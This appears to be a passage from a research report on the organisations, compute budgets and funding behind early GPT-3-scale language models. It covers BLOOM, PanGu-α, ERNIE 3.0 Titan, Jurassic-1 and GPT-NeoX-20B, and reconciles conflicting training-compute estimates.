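| Microsoft and NVIDIA | The training software, and some of its developers' time |
| Universities, EleutherAI, LightOn and others | Much of the design and evaluation |
| Volunteers in 38 countries | Most of the work on sources, languages, prompts, ethics and the licence |

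### Two accounts of the same project

BigScience describes BLOOM as the work of an open research collaboration that Hugging Face co-founded and hosted. Le Scao and colleagues argue that this way of organising research can achieve results that no single group could. Cottier concluded that most of the money and labour came from Hugging Face and French government agencies.

Cottier's conclusion about labour cannot be right if it refers to all the hours people put in, because hundreds of volunteers looked for sources, wrote thousands of prompts and checked text in their own languages. It is much closer to the truth if it refers only to the work needed to produce the 176-billion-parameter model. Akiki and colleagues accept this, writing that significantly fewer people could have trained a multilingual model: some of the modelling groups, the engineering group and whoever was needed to filter an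 existing collection such as OSCAR.

They add that such a model would not have met the project's aims of responsibility and inclusion, which is a fair defence. The volunteers influenced which languages BLOOM covers, how its training text was documented and the terms of its release. Its licence lets anyone download and use the weights free of charge, but forbids 13 kinds of use that the developers considered harmful. A company working alone could have published its weights on the same terms, but it would have had less reason to spend a year working them out.

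The number of participants helps explain why BLOOM took the form it did, but it is poor evidence of how many people are needed to train a model of that scale. Bekman's estimate is more useful for that. A few dozen designers and a handful of engineers make a team about the same size as those behind GPT-3 and OPT-175B.

Cottier names only the company and the state, leaving out Microsoft and NVIDIA, two of the largest companies in the industry, whose software and staff supported BLOOM's engineering. The account also omits the outside researchers who supervised the design.

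### Would it have worked without Hugging Face?

Akiki and colleagues call it "far from certain" that the BLOOM project would have achieved what it did without the staff Hugging Face provided. Volunteers were slow to reach consensus, but the schedule of the Jean Zay supercomputer imposed fixed deadlines. When a decision or a milestone was due, Hugging Face often assigned its own people to get it done. The company also provided a full-time and a part-time manager, without whom planning would have been even harder.

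Three of the paper's seven authors, including Wolf, worked for Hugging Face, so they had some interest in emphasizing the company's role. But they also had an interest in presenting BigScience as a success for open collaboration, and the admission weakens that story. The admission is also consistent with the contributor lists, where people from Hugging Face make up most of the core engineering team.

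That makes the company essential to the project as it happened, but another organisation might have filled the same role, because others had the necessary skills. EleutherAI's volunteers trained GPT-NeoX-20B at about the same time, and Stella Biderman, one of their leading contributors, also helped design BLOOM. French universities and public institutes had dozens of language researchers, many of whom took part in the project. If GENCI had given the same computing time to EleutherAI and a few French laboratories, they might well have trained a model of this size.

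They would still have needed funding for several engineers and a manager to work on one project for over a year. Academic grants rarely cover that, and researchers build careers on papers more than on keeping a cluster running. Volunteers can do the work, as EleutherAI showed, but only if a few of them have the time. Hugging Face could assign experienced staff as soon as it decided to. It also started the project, and no French university had proposed a similar one for the same machine.

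The state's contribution was easier to replace, in principle. Hugging Face had raised about $40 million in 2021, and renting the chips for the final run would have cost less than a tenth of that. But its investors might not have agreed to spend the money on a model the company meant to give away. Without the grant, the project would probably have produced a smaller model or none at all.

BLOOM is therefore consistent with Cottier's claim that every GPT-3-scale model of the period involved a well-funded machine-learning company. But it also shows that the company could be small and did not have to own or pay for the computers.

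### What came next

BigScience ended as an organised effort with its closing workshop in May 2022, though some groups carried on. Akiki and colleagues name three successors: BigCode, for models that write code; BigLAM, for data from libraries, archives and museums; and a European Commission-funded consortium for models that combine speech and text.

BigCode came closest to repeating the experiment. Hugging Face and ServiceNow, an American software company, led it as another open collaboration with working groups. In May 2023 it released StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters. The model was trained on one trillion tokens, mostly code, which puts its training compute at 9.3e22 FLOP, just below the GPT-3-scale threshold. The largest StarCoder2 model followed in February 2024, with about 15 billion parameters and more than four trillion training tokens. Training it took roughly 3.9e23 FLOP,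 as much as BLOOM. Like BLOOM, it relied on a sponsor for computing, in this case NVIDIA, which trained the model on its own machines and also supplied the engineers.

Hugging Face later trained models by itself. In July 2025 it released SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens. That comes to 2.0e23 FLOP, twice the threshold, though the model has less than a fiftieth of BLOOM's parameters. The company used 384 chips, as many as BigScience had, but they were H100s and the run took 24 days. Three years after BLOOM, Hugging Face could do a training run of this scale without a public supercomputer or hundreds of volunteers.

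Developers also kept using Jean Zay to train language models after GENCI added H100s to it. Lucie-7B, released in January 2025, has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained there on about 3.1 trillion tokens, using 1.2e23 FLOP. Linagora, a French software company, led the work with an open community called OpenLLM-France. Much like BLOOM, the project used public chips and had a small company in charge and outside researchers contributing, though far fewer people took part.

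## What did state laboratories contribute to PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan?

Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-sponsored institute in Shenzhen, took part in the projects behind two Chinese models of 2021. Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and AI chips, built PanGu-α with several partners, and Baidu built ERNIE 3.0 Titan. The division of labour is harder to establish for these models than for BLOOM, where the French state lent the developers a computer and a company supplied most of the core engineers.

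### Three state-sponsored laboratories

The Chinese government has usually funded research through grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. Ding and Xiao found that many large AI models instead relied on three government-sponsored laboratories, which pooled money, staff and equipment from the state, companies and universities. They call this a "big science" approach and think it may suit large models better because training them costs so much. An ordinary grant supports a research group's own project and would rarely cover a cluster of two thousand chips, whereas a standing laboratory can buy or borrow such a cluster, employ people to run it and share it among several projects.

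| Laboratory | City | Founded | Founders or sponsors | Models among Ding and Xiao's 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Lab | Hangzhou | September 2017 | Zhejiang's provincial government, Zhejiang University, Alibaba | 1 |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Shenzhen | March 2018 | provincial-level government | 2 |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Beijing | November 2018 | science ministry, Beijing's Communist Party committee and city government | 9 |

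Peng Cheng Laboratory opened after a series of talks in which President Xi Jinping stressed the importance of technology to Shenzhen and the surrounding Guangdong province. It works mainly with universities in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore. Alibaba is one of Zhejiang Lab's founders, so that lab's ownership is mixed.

BAAI is the most prominent of the three and, in Ding and Xiao's view, China's most ambitious effort aimed explicitly at artificial general intelligence. It depended heavily on Tsinghua University, which co-developed seven of its nine models. BAAI developed the other two alone, AltDiffusion (for text and images) and ALM 1.0 (for Arabic), and released both in November 2022. Ding and Xiao give no size or training compute for either.

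BAAI also had trouble managing large collaborations. In April 2022 it admitted that a 200-page review of large models, with nearly 100 co-authors, contained plagiarised passages. Readers had found them in more than ten sections. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had handed the writing to graduate students and given some of them only a week.

Another of the 26 models, Zidong Taichu, came from a state body working alone, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which released it in September 2021. It has 100 billion parameters, handles images, text and sound, and was trained on Huawei chips. A model of that size needs about 167 billion training tokens to reach 1e23 FLOP. Ding and Xiao give no token count or compute for it, and much of its training was presumably on images and sound, so there is no good reason to count it as reaching that threshold.

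### BaGuaLu and the Sunway supercomputer

BaGuaLu is the best example of a large model trained on a state supercomputer. Researchers from Tsinghua, BAAI, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab presented it in April 2022. They used more than 37 million cores of the Chinese-made processors in the New Generation Sunway machine at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi.

Ding and Xiao describe the Sunway machine as exascale, meaning it can do about 1e18 operations a second. At that speed it would do 1e23 FLOP in 28 hours and match GPT-3's training compute in less than four days. Real training runs well below a machine's top speed, but even at a tenth of that speed the Sunway would reach 1e23 FLOP in 12 days. By 2022, the Chinese state owned at least one machine with enough raw speed to train a GPT-3-scale model.

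BaGuaLu does not show that anyone had used the machine for that. Its parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Ding and Xiao write that the team trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, but their table gives 14.5 trillion for the model and 174 trillion as the most the system could handle. They report no training compute, token count or test scores. BaGuaLu is better evidence that the team could run a very large model on unusual hardware than that it trained one long enough to be useful.

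### Who built PanGu-α?

Huawei's part is the easiest to identify. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren et al., 2021) describes training the model on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips with MindSpore, Huawei's software for building and training neural networks. Every job ran through ModelArts, a Huawei cloud service. Huawei also supplied experience with language models. Four of the 38 authors, Xiaozhe Ren, Yi Liao, Xin Jiang and Qun Liu, had already worked on NEZHA, Huawei's earlier Chinese language model.

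The other partners' contributions are less clear because the PanGu-α paper gives no affiliations. In the acknowledgements, Zeng and colleagues thank two Huawei research units, Peking University's school of electronics and computer science, and Peng Cheng Laboratory, but do not say what each did.

Peng Cheng Laboratory seems to have had at least one person in a leading role on PanGu-α and to have helped distribute the model. Wei Zeng, the first of the PanGu-α paper's four lead authors, also appears on the ERNIE 3.0 Titan paper, which gives his affiliation as Peng Cheng Laboratory. When Baidu's researchers later tested PanGu-α against their own model, they took it from a code repository that carries the laboratory's initials.

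Peng Cheng Laboratory probably also provided the computer for PanGu-α. Zeng and colleagues do not name the owner of the 2,048 chips they used, but eight months later Baidu was training ERNIE 3.0 Titan on up to 1,920 Ascend 910s at the laboratory, and there cannot have been many clusters of that size and type in 2021. If it was the same machine, the arrangement was a little like BLOOM's, with a public institute providing the computing and a company much of the expertise. Unlike BLOOM's industrial partner, however, Huawei had also made the chips.

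Peking University's contribution is hard to separate from the laboratory's because some people belonged to both. Yonghong Tian, the last-named author, was a professor at the university and also worked at the laboratory.

There is even less evidence about Recurrent AI, a Chinese start-up. Ding and Xiao list it among PanGu-α's four developers, but Zeng and colleagues do not mention it, so their paper does not show whether it worked on the model, the software or the training text. Some of the paper's authors may have worked there.

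Zeng and colleagues built PanGu-α's training text from nearly 80 terabytes of raw material, mostly web pages, which they reduced to 1.1 terabytes. They removed advertisements, duplicates and pages with too little Chinese, along with any document containing more than three words from a list of 724 "sensitive" ones. They did this on eight high-performance servers. The paper does not credit the work to any one partner, and a university group could have done it.

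### Spreading the model over 2,048 chips

Storing PanGu-α takes about 750 gigabytes of memory and training it takes several times more, but a chip of the time had only 30 to 40 gigabytes. Zeng and colleagues combined five techniques to fit the model in memory and keep the chips in use. They used tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, as in Megatron-LM. They also divided the optimizer's running averages among the chips, as DeepSpeed does, and recalculated activations instead of storing them.

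The team matched these techniques to the speed of the connections between chips. Chips in the same server exchange data fastest, servers in the same rack more slowly, and separate racks most slowly. Tensor parallelism needs the most communication, so the team kept it inside a server, where eight chips shared each layer. They divided PanGu-α's 64 layers into 16 groups of four and gave each group to a different server in the rack. One rack therefore held a complete model on 8 × 16 = 128 chips. Sixteen such racks, each working on different text, made up the full 2,048 chips.

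Huawei's MindSpore software automated much of the work of splitting the model across chips. A developer could write the model as if for a single chip and add short notes on how to split each operation, and MindSpore would determine what data the chips had to exchange. NVIDIA's customers already had Megatron-LM for this, but Huawei had to provide an equivalent before anyone could train a model of this size on its chips. MindSpore was probably Huawei's most important contribution after the chips.

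### How much computing did PanGu-α use?

Estimates of PanGu-α's training compute differ by a factor of ten, ranging from well below the threshold for a GPT-3-scale model to more than GPT-3 used.

The disagreement is about the number of training tokens. Cottier read about 40 billion off a graph of the model's loss during training, and Ding and Xiao give the same number. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 5.0e22 FLOP. Ding and Xiao report 5.83e22 FLOP in a table and 6.9e22 in the text. The higher figure probably includes the repeated forward passes, since it is close to the 6.6e22 obtained with eight FLOP per parameter per token.

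The training schedule in the same paper implies far more. Zeng and colleagues list 130,000 steps with 2,048 sequences each, then another 130,000 steps with 1,024 sequences each. Every sequence had 1,024 tokens:

(130,000 × 2,048 + 130,000 × 1,024) × 1,024 = 409 billion tokens

With 207 billion parameters, that makes 5.1e23 FLOP, 60 percent more than GPT-3.

The paper's account of the training mix gives a third estimate. Zeng and colleagues report 25.8 billion tokens for a group of public datasets, which they say the model went through 3.65 times. That figure must include the repetitions, because the datasets take up only 27.9 gigabytes and a Chinese character normally takes three bytes, which leaves too little room for 25.8 billion tokens of distinct text. The datasets made up 10.23 percent of the mix, which implies a total of 25.8/0.1023, or 252 billion tokens. The figures for books and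 news imply almost the same total, as do those for encyclopedias once their repetitions are included. Only the figures for web pages imply a different total, 281 billion.

| Basis of the estimate | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph of the training loss | about 40 billion | 5.0e22 |
| Training mix | about 252 billion | 3.1e23 |
| Steps and batch sizes | 409 billion | 5.1e23 |

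The middle figure is almost exactly GPT-3's 3.14e23. This may be a coincidence, or the team may have planned to use as much compute as OpenAI had.

Zeng and colleagues report that they switched from 2,048 chips to 1,024 partway through training, to free the others for different experiments. They presumably did so at step 130,000, when the batch size halves. According to the schedule, the model had seen 273 billion tokens by then, so an unfinished run probably doesn't explain why the paper gives a lower token count than its schedule implies.

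A misplaced zero could also explain the discrepancy. The loss graph's caption defines the number of tokens as steps × batch size × sequence length, so the graph and the schedule should agree, but they differ by a factor of almost exactly ten. Two phases of 13,000 steps would give 41 billion tokens, in line with the graph. It is equally possible that the schedule is right and the graph's scale is wrong.

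The hardware could fit either the full training schedule or a run of only 40 billion tokens. Huawei rated the Ascend 910 at 256 teraFLOP/s. The training text included web pages from December 2020 and the paper appeared on 26 April 2021, which left less than four months for the run. Finishing the full schedule in that time would have required an average utilisation of at least 13 percent. Meta later got 36 percent from NVIDIA's A100s, so 13 percent was a modest target, but a team using new chips and new software could have missed it. Training on 40 billion tokens would have required a little over 1 percent.

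The losses also leave it unclear whether training of the largest model stopped early. Its final training loss was 2.49, compared with 2.58 for the version with 13 billion parameters and 2.64 for the one with 2.6 billion. A gain of 0.09 from a model 16 times as large looks small, but it lies between the gaps expected for a short and a long training run. By the paper's schedule, the 13-billion-parameter version saw 88 billion tokens. Under the scaling formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the largest model's loss should be 0.02 lower than that version's if it saw 40 billion tokens, and 0.18 lower if it saw 409 billion.

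The actual gap was between the two figures. On held-out web text it was slightly larger, about 0.13, which still matches neither. Taken at face value, gaps of 0.09 to 0.13 imply roughly 90 to 150 billion tokens, or 1.1e23 to 1.9e23 FLOP. But the comparison is unfair because the models were trained on different mixes of text. Web pages made up 63 percent of the largest model's mix and only 10 percent of the smaller models', so the largest model has an advantage on web text, and the training losses were measured on different text.

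Zeng and colleagues write that their models are "still under-trained" because the losses were still falling when training ended. By DeepMind's later rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 207 billion parameters should be trained on about 4.1 trillion tokens, ten times the highest of these estimates.

The lack of test results for the largest model is harder to reconcile with a long training run. Zeng and colleagues tested the two smaller models on at least 16 Chinese tasks, and the 13-billion-parameter model beat the 2.6-billion one by three points on average. For the largest model, they report only its error at predicting text and a selection of its writing, such as poems, dialogue and summaries. They judged that people would accept roughly 90 percent of its output in its best genres. A team that had used more compute than OpenAI and trained a larger model would normally want to publish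 its scores, and testing such a model, though expensive, costs far less than training it.

The low estimate therefore seems somewhat more likely, mainly because of the missing scores. Cottier was reasonable to leave PanGu-α off his list, but the evidence is too contradictory to exclude it with confidence. If the higher figures are right, PanGu-α was the first GPT-3-scale model announced after GPT-3, a month before Naver's HyperCLOVA. It would still fit his claim that every such model involved a well-funded company, because Huawei was central to the project.

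### Baidu's model on the laboratory's chips

ERNIE 3.0 Titan was mainly Baidu's work. It is an enlarged version of ERNIE 3.0, a 10-billion-parameter model that Baidu released in July 2021. Baidu trained Titan with PaddlePaddle, its own training software, on Chinese text it had collected for the smaller model.

*ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists 29 authors, 25 from Baidu and four from Peng Cheng Laboratory. The four include Yang Xiang, who shared first authorship with two people from Baidu, and Wen Gao, the laboratory's director. A third, Wei Zeng, also co-wrote a separate paper on PaddlePaddle's method for training across different kinds of chip, so the laboratory seems to have helped with the engineering as well as the hardware.

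The team trained Titan on NVIDIA V100s at Baidu and Ascend 910s at the laboratory. Sun and colleagues do not say how they divided the run between the two clusters. Baidu's hardware affected the model's design, because a wider model's output layer would not have fit on a server with eight 32-gigabyte cards. The team enlarged another part of each layer instead.

The laboratory's Ascend chips were fast at large, regular calculations in low precision but slow at small ones and at inputs of varying length, both of which are common in language models. Titan's small extra layers at the top also took disproportionately long to run on these chips. The team converted inputs to fixed sizes and moved layers between chips to even out the load.

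| Arrangement of the model | Ascend chips | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1,568 | 1 |
| Adapted to the hardware | 1,920 | 2.17 |

The number of chips rose by 22 percent and the speed more than doubled, so each chip did nearly 1.8 times as much useful work. Without that engineering, an outsider given the same cluster would have lost almost half of that work. The gain also makes it more plausible that PanGu-α's run, eight months earlier, had low utilisation.

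### Twenty-eight days that belong to GPT-3

People have often misread the paper's best-known compute figure. Sun and colleagues write that training would take 28 days on 2,048 V100s at half their peak speed. Ding and Xiao took this as an estimate for Titan and converted it to about 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, which would put Titan level with GPT-3.

The passage explains why "a huge model like GPT-3" is hard to train, and its figures match GPT-3 rather than Titan. The calculation starts from 3.14e23 FLOP for 300 billion tokens, which is GPT-3's total. It also allows 2.1 terabytes for the parameters and the training algorithm's running averages. At 12 bytes per parameter, that corresponds to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Titan's 260 billion would need 3.1 terabytes.

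Ding and Xiao's table gives a different figure for Titan, 4.2e22 FLOP, which is less than a seventh of the one in their text and would mean that Titan was trained on only 27 billion tokens. They do not explain where the lower figure comes from, and the table has at least one serious error nearby. It gives 2.4e18 FLOP for the original ERNIE 3.0, but the rule of six gives 2.25e22, about 9,000 times as much, for the 375 billion tokens listed in the same row.

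Sun and colleagues do not report Titan's token count or number of training steps. They write that all their results come from an "insufficiently pre-trained" model that was still in training, so any total of tokens or steps for December 2021 would be too low for the finished model.

With 260 billion parameters, Titan would reach the 1e23 FLOP needed to qualify after training on 64 billion tokens. This would take about 61,000 steps at the largest batch size that Sun and colleagues list, 2,048 sequences of 512 tokens. The laboratory's 1,920 Ascend processors could have done this computation in eight days at 30 percent utilisation, or 24 days at 10 percent. The team probably had several months for the run, since it used ERNIE 3.0 to generate some of Titan's training text and published in late December.

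Titan's test results can also be compared with those of its well-documented predecessor, ERNIE 3.0, which has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 375 billion tokens. By the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with Titan's 260 billion parameters needs about 65 billion tokens to predict text as well, which takes 1.0e23 FLOP, almost exactly the threshold. With the 27 billion tokens implied by Ding and Xiao's table, Titan should have been worse than ERNIE 3.0.

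Titan did better on nearly all of the tests for which Baidu gave both models extra training, usually by less than a point. It gained much more on some tests without extra training, but better testing methods explain part of that. On a test of Chinese idioms, the score rose from 77.8 to 86.2, but Titan would have scored 77.3 without a new way of combining its answers. The small but consistent gains on the tests with extra training suggest that Titan had passed the threshold by the end of 2021, though perhaps not by much. The formula is only a rough guide here because it describes ordinary text prediction in English.

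Titan beat GPT-3 by eight percentage points on factual questions that Baidu's team had translated into English for GPT-3. The team also had people rate the two models' writing and reported higher average scores for Titan. Baidu chose the tests, and both comparisons used material originally in Chinese, so they do not show that Titan was better overall.

Titan's training tasks also make it difficult to count as GPT-3-scale. Cottier's definition requires a model trained to predict text one token at a time. Titan was trained to do this, but also to fill in missing words and phrases, restore the order of shuffled sentences, predict facts from a database, and distinguish real text from text generated by ERNIE 3.0. Sun and colleagues do not report how much of the computation went to each task. Under a strict reading of the definition, Titan might not qualify even if its total compute was well above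 1e23. Cottier included it anyway, which is sensible if the question is who could carry out a training run of this size, because the extra tasks made the job harder.

### Sponsor or builder?

| Contribution | PanGu-α | ERNIE 3.0 Titan |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Huawei | NVIDIA and Huawei |
| Owner of the computers | probably Peng Cheng Laboratory | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory |
| Training software | Huawei | Baidu |
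| Experience with earlier language models | Huawei | Baidu |
| Laboratory staff among the authors | at least one of four lead authors | four of 29, including one of three lead authors |

Cottier concluded from BLOOM, PanGu-α and Titan that states preferred to sponsor organisations that already had the talent rather than run such projects themselves. That describes the funding and computers well but understates Peng Cheng Laboratory's part in the work. The laboratory also provided a lead author, which a sponsor that only lends a machine does not usually do. It was both a sponsor and a junior partner on Titan, and its share in PanGu-α may have been larger.

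The laboratory's computers could have helped Baidu significantly. Baidu had trained ERNIE 3.0 on 384 V100s. At 30 percent utilisation, the same chips would need about a year to train Titan on 300 billion tokens, and the laboratory's 1,920 Ascends about 37 days. Baidu surely had more than 384 V100s, so it could probably have trained Titan alone, but perhaps not as soon. Huawei needed the laboratory's machine less, because it made the chips and could have built its own cluster.

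Both companies had another reason to cooperate. Ding and Xiao found that Chinese developers liked to advertise their use of domestic hardware and software, partly because they worried about losing access to foreign technology. PanGu-α let Huawei show that its chips and software could handle a very large model, and Titan showed that another company could use those chips too. The state had the same interest, so its support for these projects does not necessarily show how much it wanted the models themselves.

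Peng Cheng Laboratory would have found the companies harder to replace. It had the chips and some capable researchers in 2021, but in both projects it relied on a company's training software and on people who had built language models before. The software was public, so a laboratory with enough engineers could have adapted it. The two projects don't show whether Peng Cheng Laboratory had enough, because Huawei or Baidu helped with each one.

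## Could small firms and volunteer groups do it?

AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, trained a GPT-3-scale model in 2021 without a state or university partner. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, set out in 2020 to copy GPT-3 and got as far as a model with 20 billion parameters. Neither had its own large cluster. AI21 trained its model partly on text that EleutherAI had collected and released for free.

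### AI21 Labs and Jurassic-1

Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, founded AI21 with the entrepreneur Ori Goshen and Amnon Shashua, who also runs the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In August 2021 the company announced Jurassic-1, a pair of models with 7.5 billion and 178 billion parameters. The larger one, Jumbo, is close to GPT-3 in size but differs in design. *Jurassic-1* (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021) describes the two changes AI21 made.

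| | GPT-3 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 178 billion |
| Layers | 96 | 76 |
| Width of each layer | 12,288 | 13,824 |
| Vocabulary (number of different tokens) | 50,000 | 256,000 |
| English text per token | 4.4 bytes | 6.1 bytes |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion |

The first change was to use fewer, wider layers. A model of this type has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, not counting its vocabulary, so a developer can trade depth for width without changing the size. The formula gives 174 billion for both models. AI21 relied on a 2020 theory, which Shashua and Sharir had helped to write, that puts the best depth for a model of this size at about 80 layers. A wider model of the same size also runs faster, because chips must process layers in sequence but can do the calculations within a layer at the same time. In AI21's tests on identical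 hardware, the new shape cut training time by only 1.5 percent but made text generation up to 23 percent faster.

The second change was a vocabulary five times as large as GPT-3's, with whole phrases such as "bank accounts" as single tokens. Jurassic-1 needs 28 percent fewer tokens than GPT-3 for the same English text, which makes it up to 1.4 times as fast. Lieber and colleagues put the combined speedup at nearly 1.8 times, although 1.4 × 1.23 is closer to 1.7. Longer tokens also let AI21 train on 39 percent more text than OpenAI for about the same compute. Most of the benefit comes when people use the model, which suited AI21's plan to sell access to it.

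AI21 took much of the rest from others. It used the training settings that OpenAI had published for GPT-3 and tried to partly reproduce the mix of GPT-3's training text. It based its training program on the free tools DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that AI21 also told EleutherAI's researchers privately that it had trained on the Pile, their text collection.

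Even with the free tools, Lieber and colleagues ran into numbers that overflowed, parts of the network that stopped contributing, and hardware failures. They say that some of these problems needed solutions on top of DeepSpeed but don't explain the solutions, so it is hard to judge from the paper how much skill the run took.

AI21 kept the weights and sold access to the model through an online service, AI21 Studio. Customers could also train a custom version with as few as 50 to 100 examples, according to AI21 Labs' *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models*. Goshen later claimed in CTech's *AI21 Labs looking to challenge OpenAI in language model race* that AI21 had been the first company to offer such models without a waiting list. OpenAI still had one in August 2021. AI21 declined to tell a reporter what it had done about bias or whether it would let outsiders examine the model's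 output before launch, according to VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*.

### How large a bet was it?

Press reports put AI21's total funding at the time at $34.5 million or $35.4 million, presumably the same figure with two digits swapped. AI21 has not published the cost of Jurassic-1. Lieber and colleagues say only that training used more than 800 chips "over many months", without naming the chip.

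Training took about 3.2e23 FLOP, much the same as GPT-3, so the cost depends mainly on which chip is used. The estimates below use Google's price for customers who committed for a year, about $1.85 an hour. To allow for trial runs, they multiply the cost of the final run by 2.2, the median that Cottier and colleagues used in their 2024 study.

| If AI21 used | Chip-hours | Time on 800 chips | Final run | Whole project |
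|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100s, at Meta's utilisation of 36% | 0.8 million | 41 days | $1.5 million | $3.2 million |
| V100s, at OpenAI's utilisation of 20% | 3.6 million | 185 days | $6.6 million | $14 million |

"Many months" fits the V100 better, though that time may include trial runs. On these figures, computing for one model took between a tenth and two-fifths of all the money AI21 had raised, not counting salaries. A large lab could absorb the loss from a failed run of that size, but AI21 might not have survived one at the upper end of the range.

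Investors continued to back AI21, which raised another $64 million in July 2022 and had raised more than $300 million in total by the end of 2023. Cottier treats the company as a sign of how much a start-up will risk on such a model. AI21 is also the clearest example from the period of a small firm training one alone. This example does not contradict his 85 percent claim, because the company had more than three times the $10 million in his capital condition.

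### EleutherAI's plan to copy GPT-3

EleutherAI began in July 2020 on Discord, a chat service. Its first goal was a public replication of GPT-3, according to Phang, Bradley and colleagues in *EleutherAI* (2022). Most early participants were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group had no formal membership, and anyone could read nearly all of its discussions and join in.

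EleutherAI (2021) recalls, in a light-hearted history of its first year, that its founders did not expect to get very far. One of them, Connor Leahy, still had free access to Google's TPU chips from an earlier attempt to copy GPT-2, through a programme for researchers. The volunteers used the chips to train two small models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They did not release the models for months, because they saw them as practice for something far larger and did not think anyone would want them.

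They had to collect their own training text because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's. They published this collection, called the Pile, on New Year's Day 2021, with about 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources.

The next day EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave, then a little-known American cloud company, would supply enough chips to train a model of GPT-3's scale. Instead of paying, the volunteers promised to thank CoreWeave prominently, produce a compressed version of the model that would be cheaper to run, and publish the weights. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3* gives the planned size of the weights as 350 to 700 gigabytes. This matches 175 billion parameters stored at two or four bytes each, so the group was still aiming at a full-size copy.

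CoreWeave had commercial reasons for the gift. Cottier found that the company wanted to test its hardware while setting up its cloud business and to learn what customers training large models would need. It could also sell access to the finished model. On the day the volunteers announced GPT-NeoX-20B, CoreWeave and a partner opened GooseAI, a paid service that offered the model a week before it could be downloaded for free. They advertised prices up to 70 percent below OpenAI's.

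The chips arrived late because of a worldwide shortage. While they waited, the volunteers used spare TPUs to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and released it in June 2021. It performed about as well as the GPT-3 version of similar size, but training it took only about 1.5e22 FLOP, a twentieth of what the full GPT-3 took.

### The 20-billion-parameter run

CoreWeave's cluster was ready in the autumn of 2021. It had 96 A100s in 12 servers, about a tenth as many chips as Meta was using for OPT-175B around the same time. The volunteers spent two weeks getting the network between the servers working properly, then started training GPT-NeoX-20B.

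They had too little compute to test different training settings at full size, so they picked a learning rate between those OpenAI had published for its 13-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models. Partway through, they found that a mistake in their code had given each layer an extra component. It was too late to start again, and small-scale tests later suggested that the mistake made no difference. They had also set aside too little storage for saved copies of the model, so someone had to move the copies by hand, and the run crashed more than once because everyone forgot.

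EleutherAI had meant to stop after one pass through the Pile, but the model was still improving, so the group kept training until late January 2022 and released the weights on 9 February. EleutherAI's history of its second year puts the total at 400 billion training tokens, but Black and colleagues report 150,000 steps of 3.15 million tokens each, which comes to 472 billion.

Estimates of the training compute differ as well:

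| Basis | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of six, 472 billion tokens | 5.7e22 | 18% |
| 96 chips at 117 teraFLOP/s for 1,830 hours | 7.4e22 | 24% |
| Cottier's estimate | 9.3e22 | 30% |

The first two figures are consistent with each other. The published configuration shows that the program recalculated activations, so the estimate should use eight FLOP per parameter per token. That gives 7.6e22 FLOP, close to the figure calculated from the chips. With 400 billion tokens, the total would be only 6.4e22 FLOP, so the higher token count is probably right.

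Cottier's figure is exactly what 96 A100s would do in 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, so it looks like an estimate from round numbers. The measured time of 1,830 hours, or 76 days, is better evidence. The lowest figure, which excludes the repeated forward passes, is the one to compare with the GPT-3-scale threshold. By that figure, GPT-NeoX-20B falls 43 percent short of the threshold, compared with 7 percent by Cottier's.

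The same correction lowers EleutherAI's efficiency. Cottier's utilisation figure of 38 percent includes the repeated forward passes. Without them it was 29 percent, which is still good for people working in their spare time and falls between OpenAI's 20 percent and Meta's 36. At 29 percent, GPT-3's compute would have cost about $2.7 million at Google's one-year price, including preliminary work, instead of the $2 million implied by 38 percent.

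A few of those people did most of the work. The paper has 17 authors, but it describes Sid Black as lead developer and Stella Biderman as lead scientist and project manager. Three others, including an undergraduate, Eric Hallahan, helped build the training system. CoreWeave's staff also set up the computing infrastructure, so the company gave some labour as well as chips.

Testing and scaling experiments took the equivalent of another 920 hours on the cluster, bringing the sponsor's donation to about 264,000 chip-hours, worth $490,000 to $770,000 at Google's prices. But the volunteers had hardly any cash and could not afford to run all their tests on GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid interface, so they reused other people's results for some comparisons.

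### Why did EleutherAI stop at 20 billion parameters?

Participants disagree about whether compute was the limit. Black and Biderman told Cottier that it was. But a participant who commented on Cottier's summary said the group could have gone to 175 billion parameters, and that many members had not wanted to speed up a race between AI developers.

The group's statements at the time support Black and Biderman's account. In July 2021, EleutherAI wrote that its code could handle models of 175 billion parameters or more and that it was only waiting for the hardware. In its February 2022 release announcement, it again attributed months of delay to the chip shortage.

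The cluster was also too small to train a model of GPT-3's size quickly. Training one on 300 billion tokens, with repeated forward passes, takes about 4.2e23 FLOP. At the speed they reached with the smaller model, the 96 chips would have needed 433 days. To finish in three months, the volunteers would have needed about 460 chips, nearly five times as many as CoreWeave had given them. The model would just about have fitted in memory, since training needs around 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes, and the chips had 3.8 terabytes between them.

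EleutherAI's code might not have worked at GPT-3's scale, even if its design allowed for it. EleutherAI trained in float16, the number format that BigScience suspected of ruining its attempts to train a model with 104 billion parameters. Meta trained OPT-175B in the same format, but it had paid engineers and still ran into trouble during training.

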